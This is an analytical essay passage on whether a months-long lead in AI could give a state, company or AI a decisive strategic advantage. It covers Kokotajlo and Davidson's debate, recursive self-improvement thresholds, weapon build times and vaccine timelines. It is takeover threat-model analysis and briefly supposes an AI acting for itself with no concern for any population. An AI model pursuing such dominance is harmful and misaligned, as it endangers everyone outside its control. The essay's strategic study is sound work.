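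Weapons are easier to keep off the market than robots. The leader in the submarine example has no reason to sell its sensors, but it might sell general-purpose AI, which defenders could use to design quieter submarines. If the leader keeps selling the same AI that designed the sensors, the defenders will hardly lag. Withholding that AI would be easier for a government that controlled the only leading developer than for a government dealing with several competing companies.

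In a discussion of Davidson's argument, Kokotajlo accepted that companies would sell their products abroad but expected far fewer leaks. He argued that once AIs do the research, there may be no people who know the important secrets, and a foreign government could not plant a human spy among the researchers. He thought the leader could keep its AIs from leaking, and that its better AI would also protect it from hackers. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline. But he thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion, and that OpenAI had helped its rivals more by selling and publicizing o1. They also disagreed about whether copying would speed up as much as invention.

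Kokotajlo's point is stronger for a secret weapon than for the economy as a whole, because spies matter more when there is no product to buy and take apart. But some people will still know about the weapon even if AI designs it. Officials have to approve the submarine sensors, and unless robots do all the work, people have to build them and lay them at sea. Automation also makes it possible to steal the researchers themselves, since a thief who copied the leader's model weights would get its AI researchers and some of what they know.

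## What a month of lead is worth if progress accelerates

A six-month lead matters more if AI changes drastically in that time. People who argue that a lead of a few months could be decisive usually assume that AI research will become much faster than it is now. How much this acceleration would help the leader depends on whether the followers speed up too.

### From 30 years to a few months

In 2019 Christiano said he expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this for the sake of argument and combined it with his claim that a state 30 years ahead could have taken over the world. If technology advances 10 times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 years once did, so a three-year lead should be enough. If it advances 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 years, or about four months, should be enough. Kokotajlo put the chance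 at 30 percent or more that a single project or AI would then be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He used a simple model to answer skeptics who said that the rest of the world combined would innovate faster. In the model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret. A project can use its own secrets and everything that anyone has published, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more.

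Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the acceleration and live on money from investors or governments for about five years. He noted that DeepMind had never made a profit. In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut the lead to six months by the midpoint. He wrote that six months would by then be worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution.

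That figure requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, but he started with a range of 10 to 100 times. In that original range, a six-month lead is worth 5 to 50 years, and it reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo found a "big mistake" in the argument while working on an improved version of the post. He had confused a lead in private discoveries with a lead in clock time, an error he corrects in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

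Suppose the leader is one year ahead because it has 100 secret discoveries and the follower needs a year to make 100 discoveries. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the follower can make those 100 discoveries in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secrets. Whether it has that many depends on how much of everyone's progress comes from shared knowledge.

If nobody shares anything, the leader will have secrets, meaning discoveries that the follower hasn't made yet. Let N(t) be the number of discoveries the leader has made by time t. A follower that starts L months later but is otherwise identical has made N(t − L). The lag stays at L however steeply N rises, like the three seconds between the two cars in Kokotajlo's analogy. But the number of secrets, N(t) − N(t − L), grows with the pace of research. The lead needed for a decisive advantage therefore shrinks,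 and a lead that was much too short at first can become long enough without growing.

The result is different when both projects share in the acceleration. Kokotajlo supposes that 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows equally on both cars. The distance between them then grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks a lot. If all the acceleration came from the wind, the distance wouldn't grow at all. The leader would stay 100 secrets ahead, and its clock-time lead would shrink exactly as fast as the lead required.

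The table shows both extremes for a leader that starts one year ahead and needs 30 years at the old pace.

| Pace compared with the Industrial Revolution | Lead required | Actual lead if nobody shares | Actual lead if everyone shares all new discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 30 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 times | 3 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 30 times | 1 year | 1 year | 12 days |
| 100 times | 4 months | 1 year | 4 days |

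A one-month lead becomes decisive once progress is 30 times as fast, if there is no sharing. With full sharing, the leader always has a thirtieth of the lead it needs, however fast progress becomes.

Suppose we measure the leader's secrets by G, the number of years the follower would have needed to discover them at the old pace. If progress is now v times as fast, the clock-time lead is G/v years and the lead required is 30/v years. The ratio between them is G/30 whatever the value of v, so acceleration helps the leader only if it adds to the stock of secrets. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested much the same, that the ability to take over should depend on the lead in ideas, not in clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky".

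If progress is fast enough, a leader can build a large lead even when most discoveries are shared. Suppose a tenth of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work, and the follower has only public discoveries. At 100 times the old pace, the leader's secret work would add ten years to its lead every year, measured at the old pace. Starting one year ahead, it would be 30 years ahead in just under three years. At 10 times the old pace, this would take 29 years. These assumptions favor the leader, since real followers have secrets too and would probably steal some of the leader's over three years.

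In his review, Kokotajlo concludes that if the leading project produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He still thinks a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because he doesn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. G in the formula would then grow faster than it did for England, which failed to keep its early industrial technology at home.

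The 30-year rule also depends on everything speeding up together, including weapons production. In the timetable's starting case, the leader must be more than seven months ahead. If both sides could field their technology ten times as fast, three weeks would be enough. But if only research speeds up, the leader still has to spend most of a year laying sensors, so the required lead hardly changes.

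Even if only AI research sped up, the defenders would lose part of one advantage. Suppose that quieter submarines need AI three months less advanced than the sensors do, so the defenders can start three months earlier. If AI then improves ten times as fast, that head start shrinks to nine days, and the lead required falls from ten months to a little over seven.

### How a fixed lag becomes a large gap

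The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is again 2^(L/d), where L is the lag and d is the doubling time. If capability doubles every four months, a follower four months behind has half the leader's capability. If it doubles every two weeks, the same four-month lag contains almost nine doublings, and the leader is about 400 times as capable.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a 1-month lag | Ratio with a 4-month lag | Ratio with a 6-month lag |
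|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 | about 400 | about 8,400 |

These ratios assume that the lag stays the same when progress speeds up. If followers share in all new progress, the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. When both fall from four months to two weeks, the ratio remains 2.

Davidson gives an economic example in his essay for Forethought. If two economies grow at 3 percent a year and one is 50 percent larger, the smaller one needs about 14 years to reach the other's present size. Suppose growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, and the smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, still 14 years behind. That lag now contains seven doublings, so the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one and produces over 99 percent of their combined output.

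To show growth that keeps speeding up, he uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. Growth is faster in a larger economy. Suppose the smaller economy starts out growing at 3 percent a year and the other, again 50 percent larger, at 4.5 percent. The time lag between them is 11 years and never changes. The larger economy is 6 times the size of the smaller after 20 years, and 51 times after 22. Output would become infinite shortly after that, so the equation can't hold for long, but it shows how late most of the gap appears.

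However, Davidson points out that if countries trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone got the same AI at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would bring the US share to about 70 percent.

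A ratio of 128, or even 1,000, may not be decisive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this objection to Davidson. By his figures, the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson gave a reply he called more speculative, that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, which would probably let it remove its rivals' ability to retaliate at some point.

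### A six-month lead in a very fast scenario

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about whether a country six months behind could catch up by copying. Kokotajlo said copying would still happen at human speed. Even if China's economy were advancing at 100 times the normal rate, he argued, foreign engineers would take about as long as they do now to buy a new product, take it apart and work out how to make it. Davidson saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since a copier has the same kind of AI help and starts with more clues.

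Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different followers. Davidson had assumed that both sides had similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that the engineers reverse-engineering the products had none. Kokotajlo then agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if countries such as Germany and Brazil had superintelligent workforces of their own.

Davidson proposed a case between these extremes, in which the United States develops superintelligence first, China is six months behind, and Europe can use Chinese AI. Kokotajlo answered with *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write in which AI takes over AI research and greatly speeds it up. In that scenario, when the leader's research is 100 times as fast as people could manage alone, a project six months behind still has AI that is worse than the best human researchers. He therefore expected the follower to copy faster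 than people could, but much more slowly than the leader invents.

Davidson estimated that a six-month lead in a scenario like this is worth about a millionfold increase in effective compute. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and also much smarter. He said this is a much bigger advantage than the United States has had over China in the last 70 years. He accepted that a European company using Chinese AI might be too slow to catch up.

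Kokotajlo added that a follower who copied a product in only a month or two would probably have an obsolete copy. A factor of a million in six months is a factor of ten every month, so the leader's AI would have improved 10- to 100-fold in the meantime. The argument is strong for economic competition, where customers want the best robot, but weaker for defense, because a navy doesn't need the newest way of hiding a submarine if an older one still works against the sensors already in the sea.

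They also disagreed about what happens afterwards. Davidson expects software improvements to run out eventually, which would let followers reach nearly equal AI. If the leader still needed years to build up its industry, followers could catch up there too. Kokotajlo thinks software and industrial growth would overlap, and that within six months the leader would have more than half of the industry that matters for future growth. He also expects the leader to use those months to slow its rivals. Davidson doubts that this would be easy for a company, since cyberattacks are illegal and victims may detect them, while political maneuvers take time.

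Even in a scenario this fast, Kokotajlo doesn't think a head start is enough. He conceded that if Israel were six months ahead with 5 percent of the world's compute, and the United States had more than ten times as much, the United States would catch up fairly quickly.

The two men agree more than they seem to. Copying will probably protect a follower whose AI is close to the leader's, but not one whose AI is far weaker. A six-month lag could put the follower in either position, depending on how fast AI is progressing. Kokotajlo called the speed in *AI 2027* his "extremely unconfident" best guess.

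### The present pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough comparison between this scenario and the present. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that a model's score rises by 15 points with each tenfold increase in training compute (6.5 points per factor of e). The paper treats better algorithms as equivalent to more compute. Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, so effective compute at the frontier has grown about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

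At that pace, a leader one month ahead has about 20 percent more effective compute behind its best model, and a leader six months ahead has about three times as much. In the scenario Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed, progress is 12 times as fast, so a six-month lead would be worth as much as a six-year lead at the present pace.

The conversion is imprecise, partly because newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. But it is unlikely to be wrong by anything close to a factor of 12.

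The index also showed no sign of further acceleration in the winter of 2025–26. The best score rose by a little over nine points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. The scores are uncertain enough to hide a small change in speed over so short a period, but not a doubling sustained throughout it. They also can't rule out a change later in 2026.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

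Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires

r × e × s > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1 percent of growth in research effort. The proportional increase in research effort from using a model that scores one index point higher is e, and s is the 6.5 points from the regression. The value of r is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition is then met when e exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

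With a fixed amount of training compute, developers need algorithms about 15 percent more efficient to gain one index point. Further improvements are then harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes about 15 percent more research effort. If the better model adds exactly that much effort, progress continues at the same rate. If it adds more, progress speeds up, and if it adds less, progress slows unless the company hires people or buys chips.

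Their rough estimate for recent models is that each point makes engineers 9 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies couldn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent per point compounded over 16 points. At 15 percent per point, they would be about nine times as productive.

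Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, which is just one of the inputs to research. In a survey by the research organization METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2 to 4 percent per point.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the engineers' productivity rose from twice to four times the original level over just the last four points, the current figure would be 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

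The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, instead of threefold, r roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But combined with the usual four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, tenfold gains should have raised the index by about 25 points a year, and it rose by only 15. Lowering s to match the actual rise puts the threshold back up to about 12 percent. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the calculation is only weak evidence that the threshold is still ahead, and it can't be used to predict when the threshold will be crossed.

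Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful in research. In an Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, so the 100-fold figure exaggerates how much the research has changed.

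Forecasters have generally expected slower progress than the fastest scenarios require. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8 percent. At three times the present pace, effective compute would grow a thousandfold a year, and a six-month lead would be worth a factor of about 32, which is large but far less than a million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more bullish and puts the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. That ability would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

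### Temporary and narrow acceleration

Acceleration may also stop soon after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the compute, reducing one part's use to zero only halves the total. A leader that achieved this first would double its effective compute, which is worth about three and a half months of progress at the present pace. A follower six months behind would make the same gain six months later, closing most of the extra gap. The leader would have to field and use its weapon within those six months.

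They think acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow tasks, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That might help the leader with some weapons much more than with others. For example, an AI that had become far better at mathematics could improve the analysis of underwater sound, but people would still need to test the sensors against real submarines.

A shortage of chips could also limit the leader, since many new algorithms save more compute at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms don't help at all until a developer has enough training compute to use them. A leader with better algorithms but no more chips than its rivals would soon stop pulling ahead.

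### Acceleration that depends on the followers

The leader benefits most when progress accelerates quickly and its work stays secret, but secrecy might slow the acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several developers that learn from one another. Its central quantity, the reproduction number, measures how much an improvement in AI helps further research relative to how quickly that research becomes harder. A small advantage grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Burtsev shows that the number can be above 1 for the field as a whole even if it is below 1 for each developer on its own.

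For example, suppose each of two laboratories turns one unit of improvement into 0.7 units of its own next improvement and 0.4 units of the other's. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so progress is self-sustaining and accelerates. If the leader then stops sharing, each unit of its improvement produces only 0.7 units of further improvement, all in its own laboratory. The leader can still learn from the follower, but the follower can no longer build on the leader's work, so the leader loses the improvements that would have come back to it. The reproduction number falls to 0.7, and the self-sustaining acceleration ends for both. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

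A leader whose reproduction number is above 1 without outside help could stop sharing its research and continue to accelerate. In Burtsev's example of closed competition, the leading laboratory starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, the others start below 1, and little knowledge passes between them. Their capabilities diverge gradually over several years.

The time it takes to turn an improvement into a better successor model also limits how fast a small advantage can grow. Even with unlimited research effort, the advantage in Burtsev's model can't grow at a rate above ln(R)/τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the length of the development cycle. If R is 2 and the cycle takes six months, a leader that starts out twice as capable as its follower could be at most four times as capable after six months and 16 times as capable after a year.

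Burtsev's simulations show how much the value of a six-month lead could vary. In each one, AI passes a threshold representing broad competence and later one representing superintelligence. Without feedback from AI to AI research, the interval between them is 72 years, so a follower six months behind the leader is practically level with it. With weak feedback, the interval is about 12 years, and six months is still a small part of it. With the strongest feedback he tries, the interval is less than six months. If the follower went through the same process six months later and learned nothing from the leader, it would not yet have reached broad competence when the leader reached superintelligence.

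Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate different possibilities, so the simulations can't be used to judge which is likely. He also warns that rapid progress is not evidence of strong feedback, since more money and chips can also produce rapid progress. He adds that feedback can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible. Followers who watched only the benchmark scores might therefore not learn that their six-month lag had become dangerous until some time afterward.

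## The time needed to build weapons and to field defenses

Faster AI research would give the leader its design for submarine sensors sooner, but the leader would still have to make the sensors and put them in the sea. That takes experiments, a prototype, tests, mass production and trained crews. In the timetable, B is the total time for these steps, and D is the time the defenders need to take their countermeasure through the same steps. Both times vary widely between technologies. Thieves have broken into computers and taken data within days, while major American weapon programs take about 11 years to reach their first users.

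### From a design to a fielded system

The leader first has to find out whether its idea works. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes one possible route to better submarine detection. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, and ones that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. AI shows promise in the search for such materials, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. A laboratory would still have to make and measure any material that an AI proposed. Better AI could shorten this stage a lot by ruling out most candidates in simulation, at least where the theory behind the simulation is reliable.

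A prototype can't be finished until suppliers deliver its parts. The leader must then test it at sea. The noise of the ocean changes with the seasons, so a sensor that finds submarines in August may miss them in January. AI can analyze each day's recordings overnight, but the leader must still wait months to test the sensor in both seasons. It could save some time by testing many prototypes at once in different seas.

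AI can quickly plan the factory and find faults in mass production, but the leader also needs machine tools and materials to make the sensors, and ships to lay them. Crews then have to learn to act on what the sensors detect, unless the leader trusts AI to do that.

Speeding up design alone therefore has a limited effect. If design takes one year of a three-year program and AI does it in a day, the program still takes two years. To finish in a few months, the leader would also have to make the physical work several times faster.

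Making submarines quieter requires the same steps, but the navy is already using the boats and can't refit them all at once without leaving none at sea. If each refit takes six months and the docks hold a quarter of the fleet, the last boats come out after two years. The navy could change patrol routes or release decoys much sooner, and these cheaper measures may save enough submarines to retaliate.

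### Military hardware

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a review by the US Congress's auditors, covers 75 of the Pentagon's largest weapon programs. The 43 that have delivered a first usable capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from the start of the program. Another 17 that haven't delivered yet are expected to take 149 months. These times run only until some units can operate the system, so fielding it in quantity takes longer.

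Not all of this time is physically necessary. GAO blames much of it on programs that fix their requirements years in advance and rely on technology that isn't ready. The Pentagon has a faster route meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, a new version of an old aircraft, began with mature technology and reached full production within five years. Another GAO report describes an augmented-reality headset for soldiers that still had no operational capability after three attempts over eight years.

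A weapon that an AI has just invented would resemble the headset more than the fighter, because nobody would have tested its main components. AI might help engineers mature the technology faster, but it would have less effect on requirements and approvals unless the government changed how it buys weapons.

Governments can move much faster in a war. During the Gulf War of 1991, the United States produced a new bomb for deep bunkers within weeks by combining surplus artillery barrels with an existing guidance system. It dropped only two before the war ended. The Manhattan Project had far less existing technology to build on, and tested its first atomic bomb just under three years after the US Army set it up in 1942. The American stockpile then took six more years to pass the 400 bombs that planners thought they needed. So a government at war can build a new weapon in months from existing parts,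 or in a few years from new science, but building enough of them to be decisive can take much longer than building the first.

If the leader needs 11 years and the followers trail by seven months, the followers will have AI as good as the leader's original system for more than ten of those years. They may finish first if they build faster. Situational Awareness notes that in a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If the leader needs 36 months to field its sensors and a follower seven months behind needs only 24, the follower's sensors will be ready in month 31, five months before the leader's.

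### Vaccines against a new disease

The public record on biological weapons is much better for defense than for attack, because states keep offensive programs secret. In the best-known case of vaccine development, COVID-19, Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, nearly 11 months after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence.

Design took very little of the 11 months needed to develop and authorize a COVID-19 vaccine. According to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), Moderna designed its vaccine in 36 hours. American regulators authorized it about two weeks after Britain authorized Pfizer's. An AI that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved a day and a half.

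In 2021 governments and health organizations adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for wide use within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. CEPI's *100 Days Mission* estimates that meeting this target for COVID-19 could have prevented nearly 800 million infections by the end of 2021 in lower-middle-income countries alone. But IPPS, the secretariat that leads the effort, found in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (January 2026) that the target was still out of reach in many areas.

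An outbreak soon tested the target. On 17 May 2026, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Ebola virus that was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Researchers had no approved vaccine for it, but they had more than a decade of work on related viruses. Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026) reported on 13 July that the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses of an Oxford University vaccine within two weeks, but that the researchers were still waiting for regulators to let them inject the first of 50 volunteers.

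The Oxford team told Premium Times that it had gone from concept to clinic in eight weeks (*CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*). By then the outbreak had caused more than 2,500 confirmed cases. On day 100, two vaccines were in first-phase human trials, which check safety and immune response, and nobody knew whether either prevented the disease. Around the end of November, the Oxford vaccine entered a trial that could show whether it did, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC*. Congo had over 12,100 confirmed cases by then, nearly five times as many as at the first injection.

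The two weeks of manufacturing were about 7 percent of the 28 weeks between the declaration and the day the Oxford vaccine joined that trial. Some of the delay was administrative. CEPI, which funds vaccine development and was appealing for more money, reports that laboratories had tests and survivors' blood samples but lost time arranging to move samples across borders. Governments could make those arrangements in advance.

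The trial itself is harder to shorten, because researchers have to wait to see which participants fall ill. The same trial had begun in October with an existing Ebola vaccine, which doctors give to people one to 21 days after exposure. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* reported that the World Health Organization expected results to take several months, even though that vaccine was already licensed against another virus.

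A government under attack might not wait for a vaccine to be approved. When Rwanda had an outbreak of Marburg virus in 2024, the first doses of an unapproved vaccine arrived within nine days, and more than 1,700 people, mainly health workers, received it in a trial. St Vincent Times' *Sabin Vaccine Institute Begins Marburg Vaccine Trial in U.S* also reports that the vaccine's developer had been working on it with American government support since 2019. D was nine days because of those five years of work, and even then only a small group received doses.

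Updating a vaccine that regulators already trust is also quicker. Moderna's update against the omicron variant of COVID-19 took nine weeks from strain change to approval, according to CEPI. A defender facing a disease similar to a known one might therefore need about two months, plus the time to vaccinate its population. For an unfamiliar disease, a year is a more cautious assumption. Isolation and protective equipment can slow the spread in the meantime, and neither requires advanced AI.

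An attacker doesn't need clinical trials for its weapon, but a state that wants to rule the world afterwards has to protect its own people. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that a leader could withhold the cure from its enemy. The leader would first need a cure that worked, so it would face many of the same delays as the defenders, and it would have trouble vaccinating hundreds of millions of people without raising suspicion. An AI acting for itself might not care about protecting any population, so its B could be much shorter than a state's.

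### Software

Software needs no factory, so once an AI has written a working attack program, the leader can run many copies the same day if it has the computers. The attackers may also be finished before the victim notices anything, as Farhang and Grossklags found with data breaches. Defenders can copy a repaired program just as easily, but each organization has to test and install it, and many are slow to do so.

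Software can still take years when it has to fit into a large institution. The US Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new, software-heavy control system for GPS satellites. In late 2025, according to GAO, the service's head of acquisition recommended canceling it. An attacker who only wants to break a system can skip most of the work its owner has to do to make it reliable.

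But the effects of a cyberattack may be temporary. If the leader shuts down an enemy's command network and the enemy can restore it from backups in two weeks, the leader has only that long to win. It would need troops, missiles or drones ready to exploit the shutdown, and some of these may have taken years to build. A short B for the attack program is therefore enough only if the leader already has the other forces it needs, or if the software alone can do lasting damage.

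### The case for very short build times

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the military progress of the 20th century in less than a decade. An army would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. He expects billions of automated scientists to do the research and robots to take over the physical work. Robot factories would then build more robot factories, and the leader could make millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much frictions could slow progress.

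Aschenbrenner thinks this could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. Even growth that fast would give the leader only a small economic advantage from a lead of a few months. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in about two years and eight months, and a six-month lead makes the leader's economy only 14 percent larger than that of a follower on the same path. For a lead of months to be decisive, the leader has to rely on weapons that need little new industry. He suggests some, including small swarms of drones that threaten an enemy's leaders and hacking that disables its armed forces.

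Pruet and colleagues use submarines to show how badly fast science could upset military planning. They imagine that by 2030, AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress, reaching a level otherwise expected around 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them made its first patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life.

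The example is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues decline to predict when such advances will happen. It describes scientific knowledge, so the sensors would still have to be tested and produced. If that took the usual 11 years, sensors based on the science of 2040 would arrive in 2051. But the defenders' problem would be worse, because navies keep submarines for decades and can't redesign a hull each time the science improves. The example is better evidence that D could be very long than that B could be very short.

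### Why armed forces may take years to use AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, whose effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations can change how they work. They also doubt that AI will always speed up science. Pruet and colleagues quote their warning that AI could make better predictions from a wrong theory, which might lead researchers to keep the theory longer. For example, an AI could learn to predict underwater sound very well in familiar seas while its owners see no sign that it would fail under Arctic ice.

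Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials, many of whom thought adoption would matter more than the technology. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to a man with his jaw wired shut in front of a feast. Factory owners similarly missed most of the benefits of electricity at first, because they only used it to replace their old central power source.

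An article in The Cipher Brief claims that armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, so an American lead of three to six months over China means little. The article doesn't measure how long adoption takes, but it does explain the delay. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, points to the gap between a prototype and a system that soldiers trust. To close that gap, the Pentagon needs clean data, secure places to run the AI, clear rules about who is responsible, and connections to old equipment. For instance, the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that link early in a war.

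Much of this delay comes from choices that a government could change. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. Ukraine has adapted AI-guided drones during the fighting. A government that believed it had a decisive weapon would probably give it to a special organization instead of the usual channels, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. The usual delays therefore better predict how long it would take to change a whole army than how long one secret program would take.

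The same delays affect the defenders. If the leader's AI operates its own weapon and the defenders have to retrain a navy, slow institutions lengthen D much more than B.

### How fast a company could build up its industry

A company would have to build more than a state because it starts with so little industry. In Davidson's scenario for one company outgrowing the rest of the world, the company first gains a monopoly on the best AI, and with it nearly all of the world's capacity for mental work. It then needs more machines, factories and other productive capital than everyone else combined. Davidson values the world's stock of such capital at about $400 trillion, or four times the annual output of $100 trillion.

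The company can't simply buy that much. Even $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, would leave it far behind. Its robots and factories would have to build more robots and factories. Davidson generously gives the company $1 trillion of capital to start with and nine more months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends with

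$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is enough. Davidson would bet against such fast growth immediately after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the mental work people do. He estimates that capital would then take about a year to double.

More generally, if the doubling time is d and the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion, the company needs log₂(400), or about 8.6, doublings, which take about 8.6d.

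| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

If its capital doubled every year, the company would own less than half a percent of the world's capital when its rival caught up. Starting with ten times as much capital would save only 3.3 doublings, so the speed of doubling matters far more than the company's initial wealth.

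Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also estimates a doubling time of roughly a year from data about American industry. His figure is for the output of a fully automated economy, so it assumes that robots can already do all the work.

Davidson later added a note saying that he should have considered the AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, when AI has improved its own software as far as it quickly can. Such AI would be much more capable than the first general AI and might design machines that reproduce faster. He therefore finds it more plausible that a company could outgrow the world in time, but the note gives no new doubling time. Doubling the number of robots every month would still require mines, power plants and chip factories to grow as fast, unless better designs needed much less material, power and chips.

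The company might not have to own most of the world's capital to gain military dominance. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain a 30-year technological advantage, which would be enough. If both economies follow the same path and double their output every year, the leader needs a one-year lead to be twice as large. A six-month lead makes it only 41 percent larger.

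The leader may need even less time to build a particular weapon. A government or a very rich company could buy or convert enough factories to make submarine sensors without waiting for robots to multiply. Davidson's arithmetic is a strong reason to doubt that a company could win through growth within months, but it doesn't set a minimum time for building one decisive device.

### When slow construction helps the leader

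Whether slow construction helps the leader or the defenders depends on which side has more to build. The table applies the timetable to some of the durations above. It assumes that the defenders know about the weapon from the start, that their countermeasure needs AI as good as the leader's, and that the leader must use the weapon for a month to win. All times are in months.

| Leader's build time | Defenders' fielding time | Lead must exceed |
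|---|---|---|
| 132 (average American program) | 12 | 121 |
| 60 (the Pentagon's faster route) | 12 | 49 |
| 132 | 132 | 1 |
| 13 (ten times faster than average) | 12 | 2 |
| 13 | 132 | No lead needed |

If the leader takes 11 years to build the weapon and the defenders can improvise a countermeasure in one, the leader needs a lead of more than ten years. But if the defenders also need 11 years, a lead of just over a month is enough. People who expect slow factories to protect the world from a decisive weapon are assuming that the defenders can mostly use what they already have. If only the leader's factories become ten times as fast, the defenders lose even with equally good AI, unless they use that AI to build the weapon themselves.

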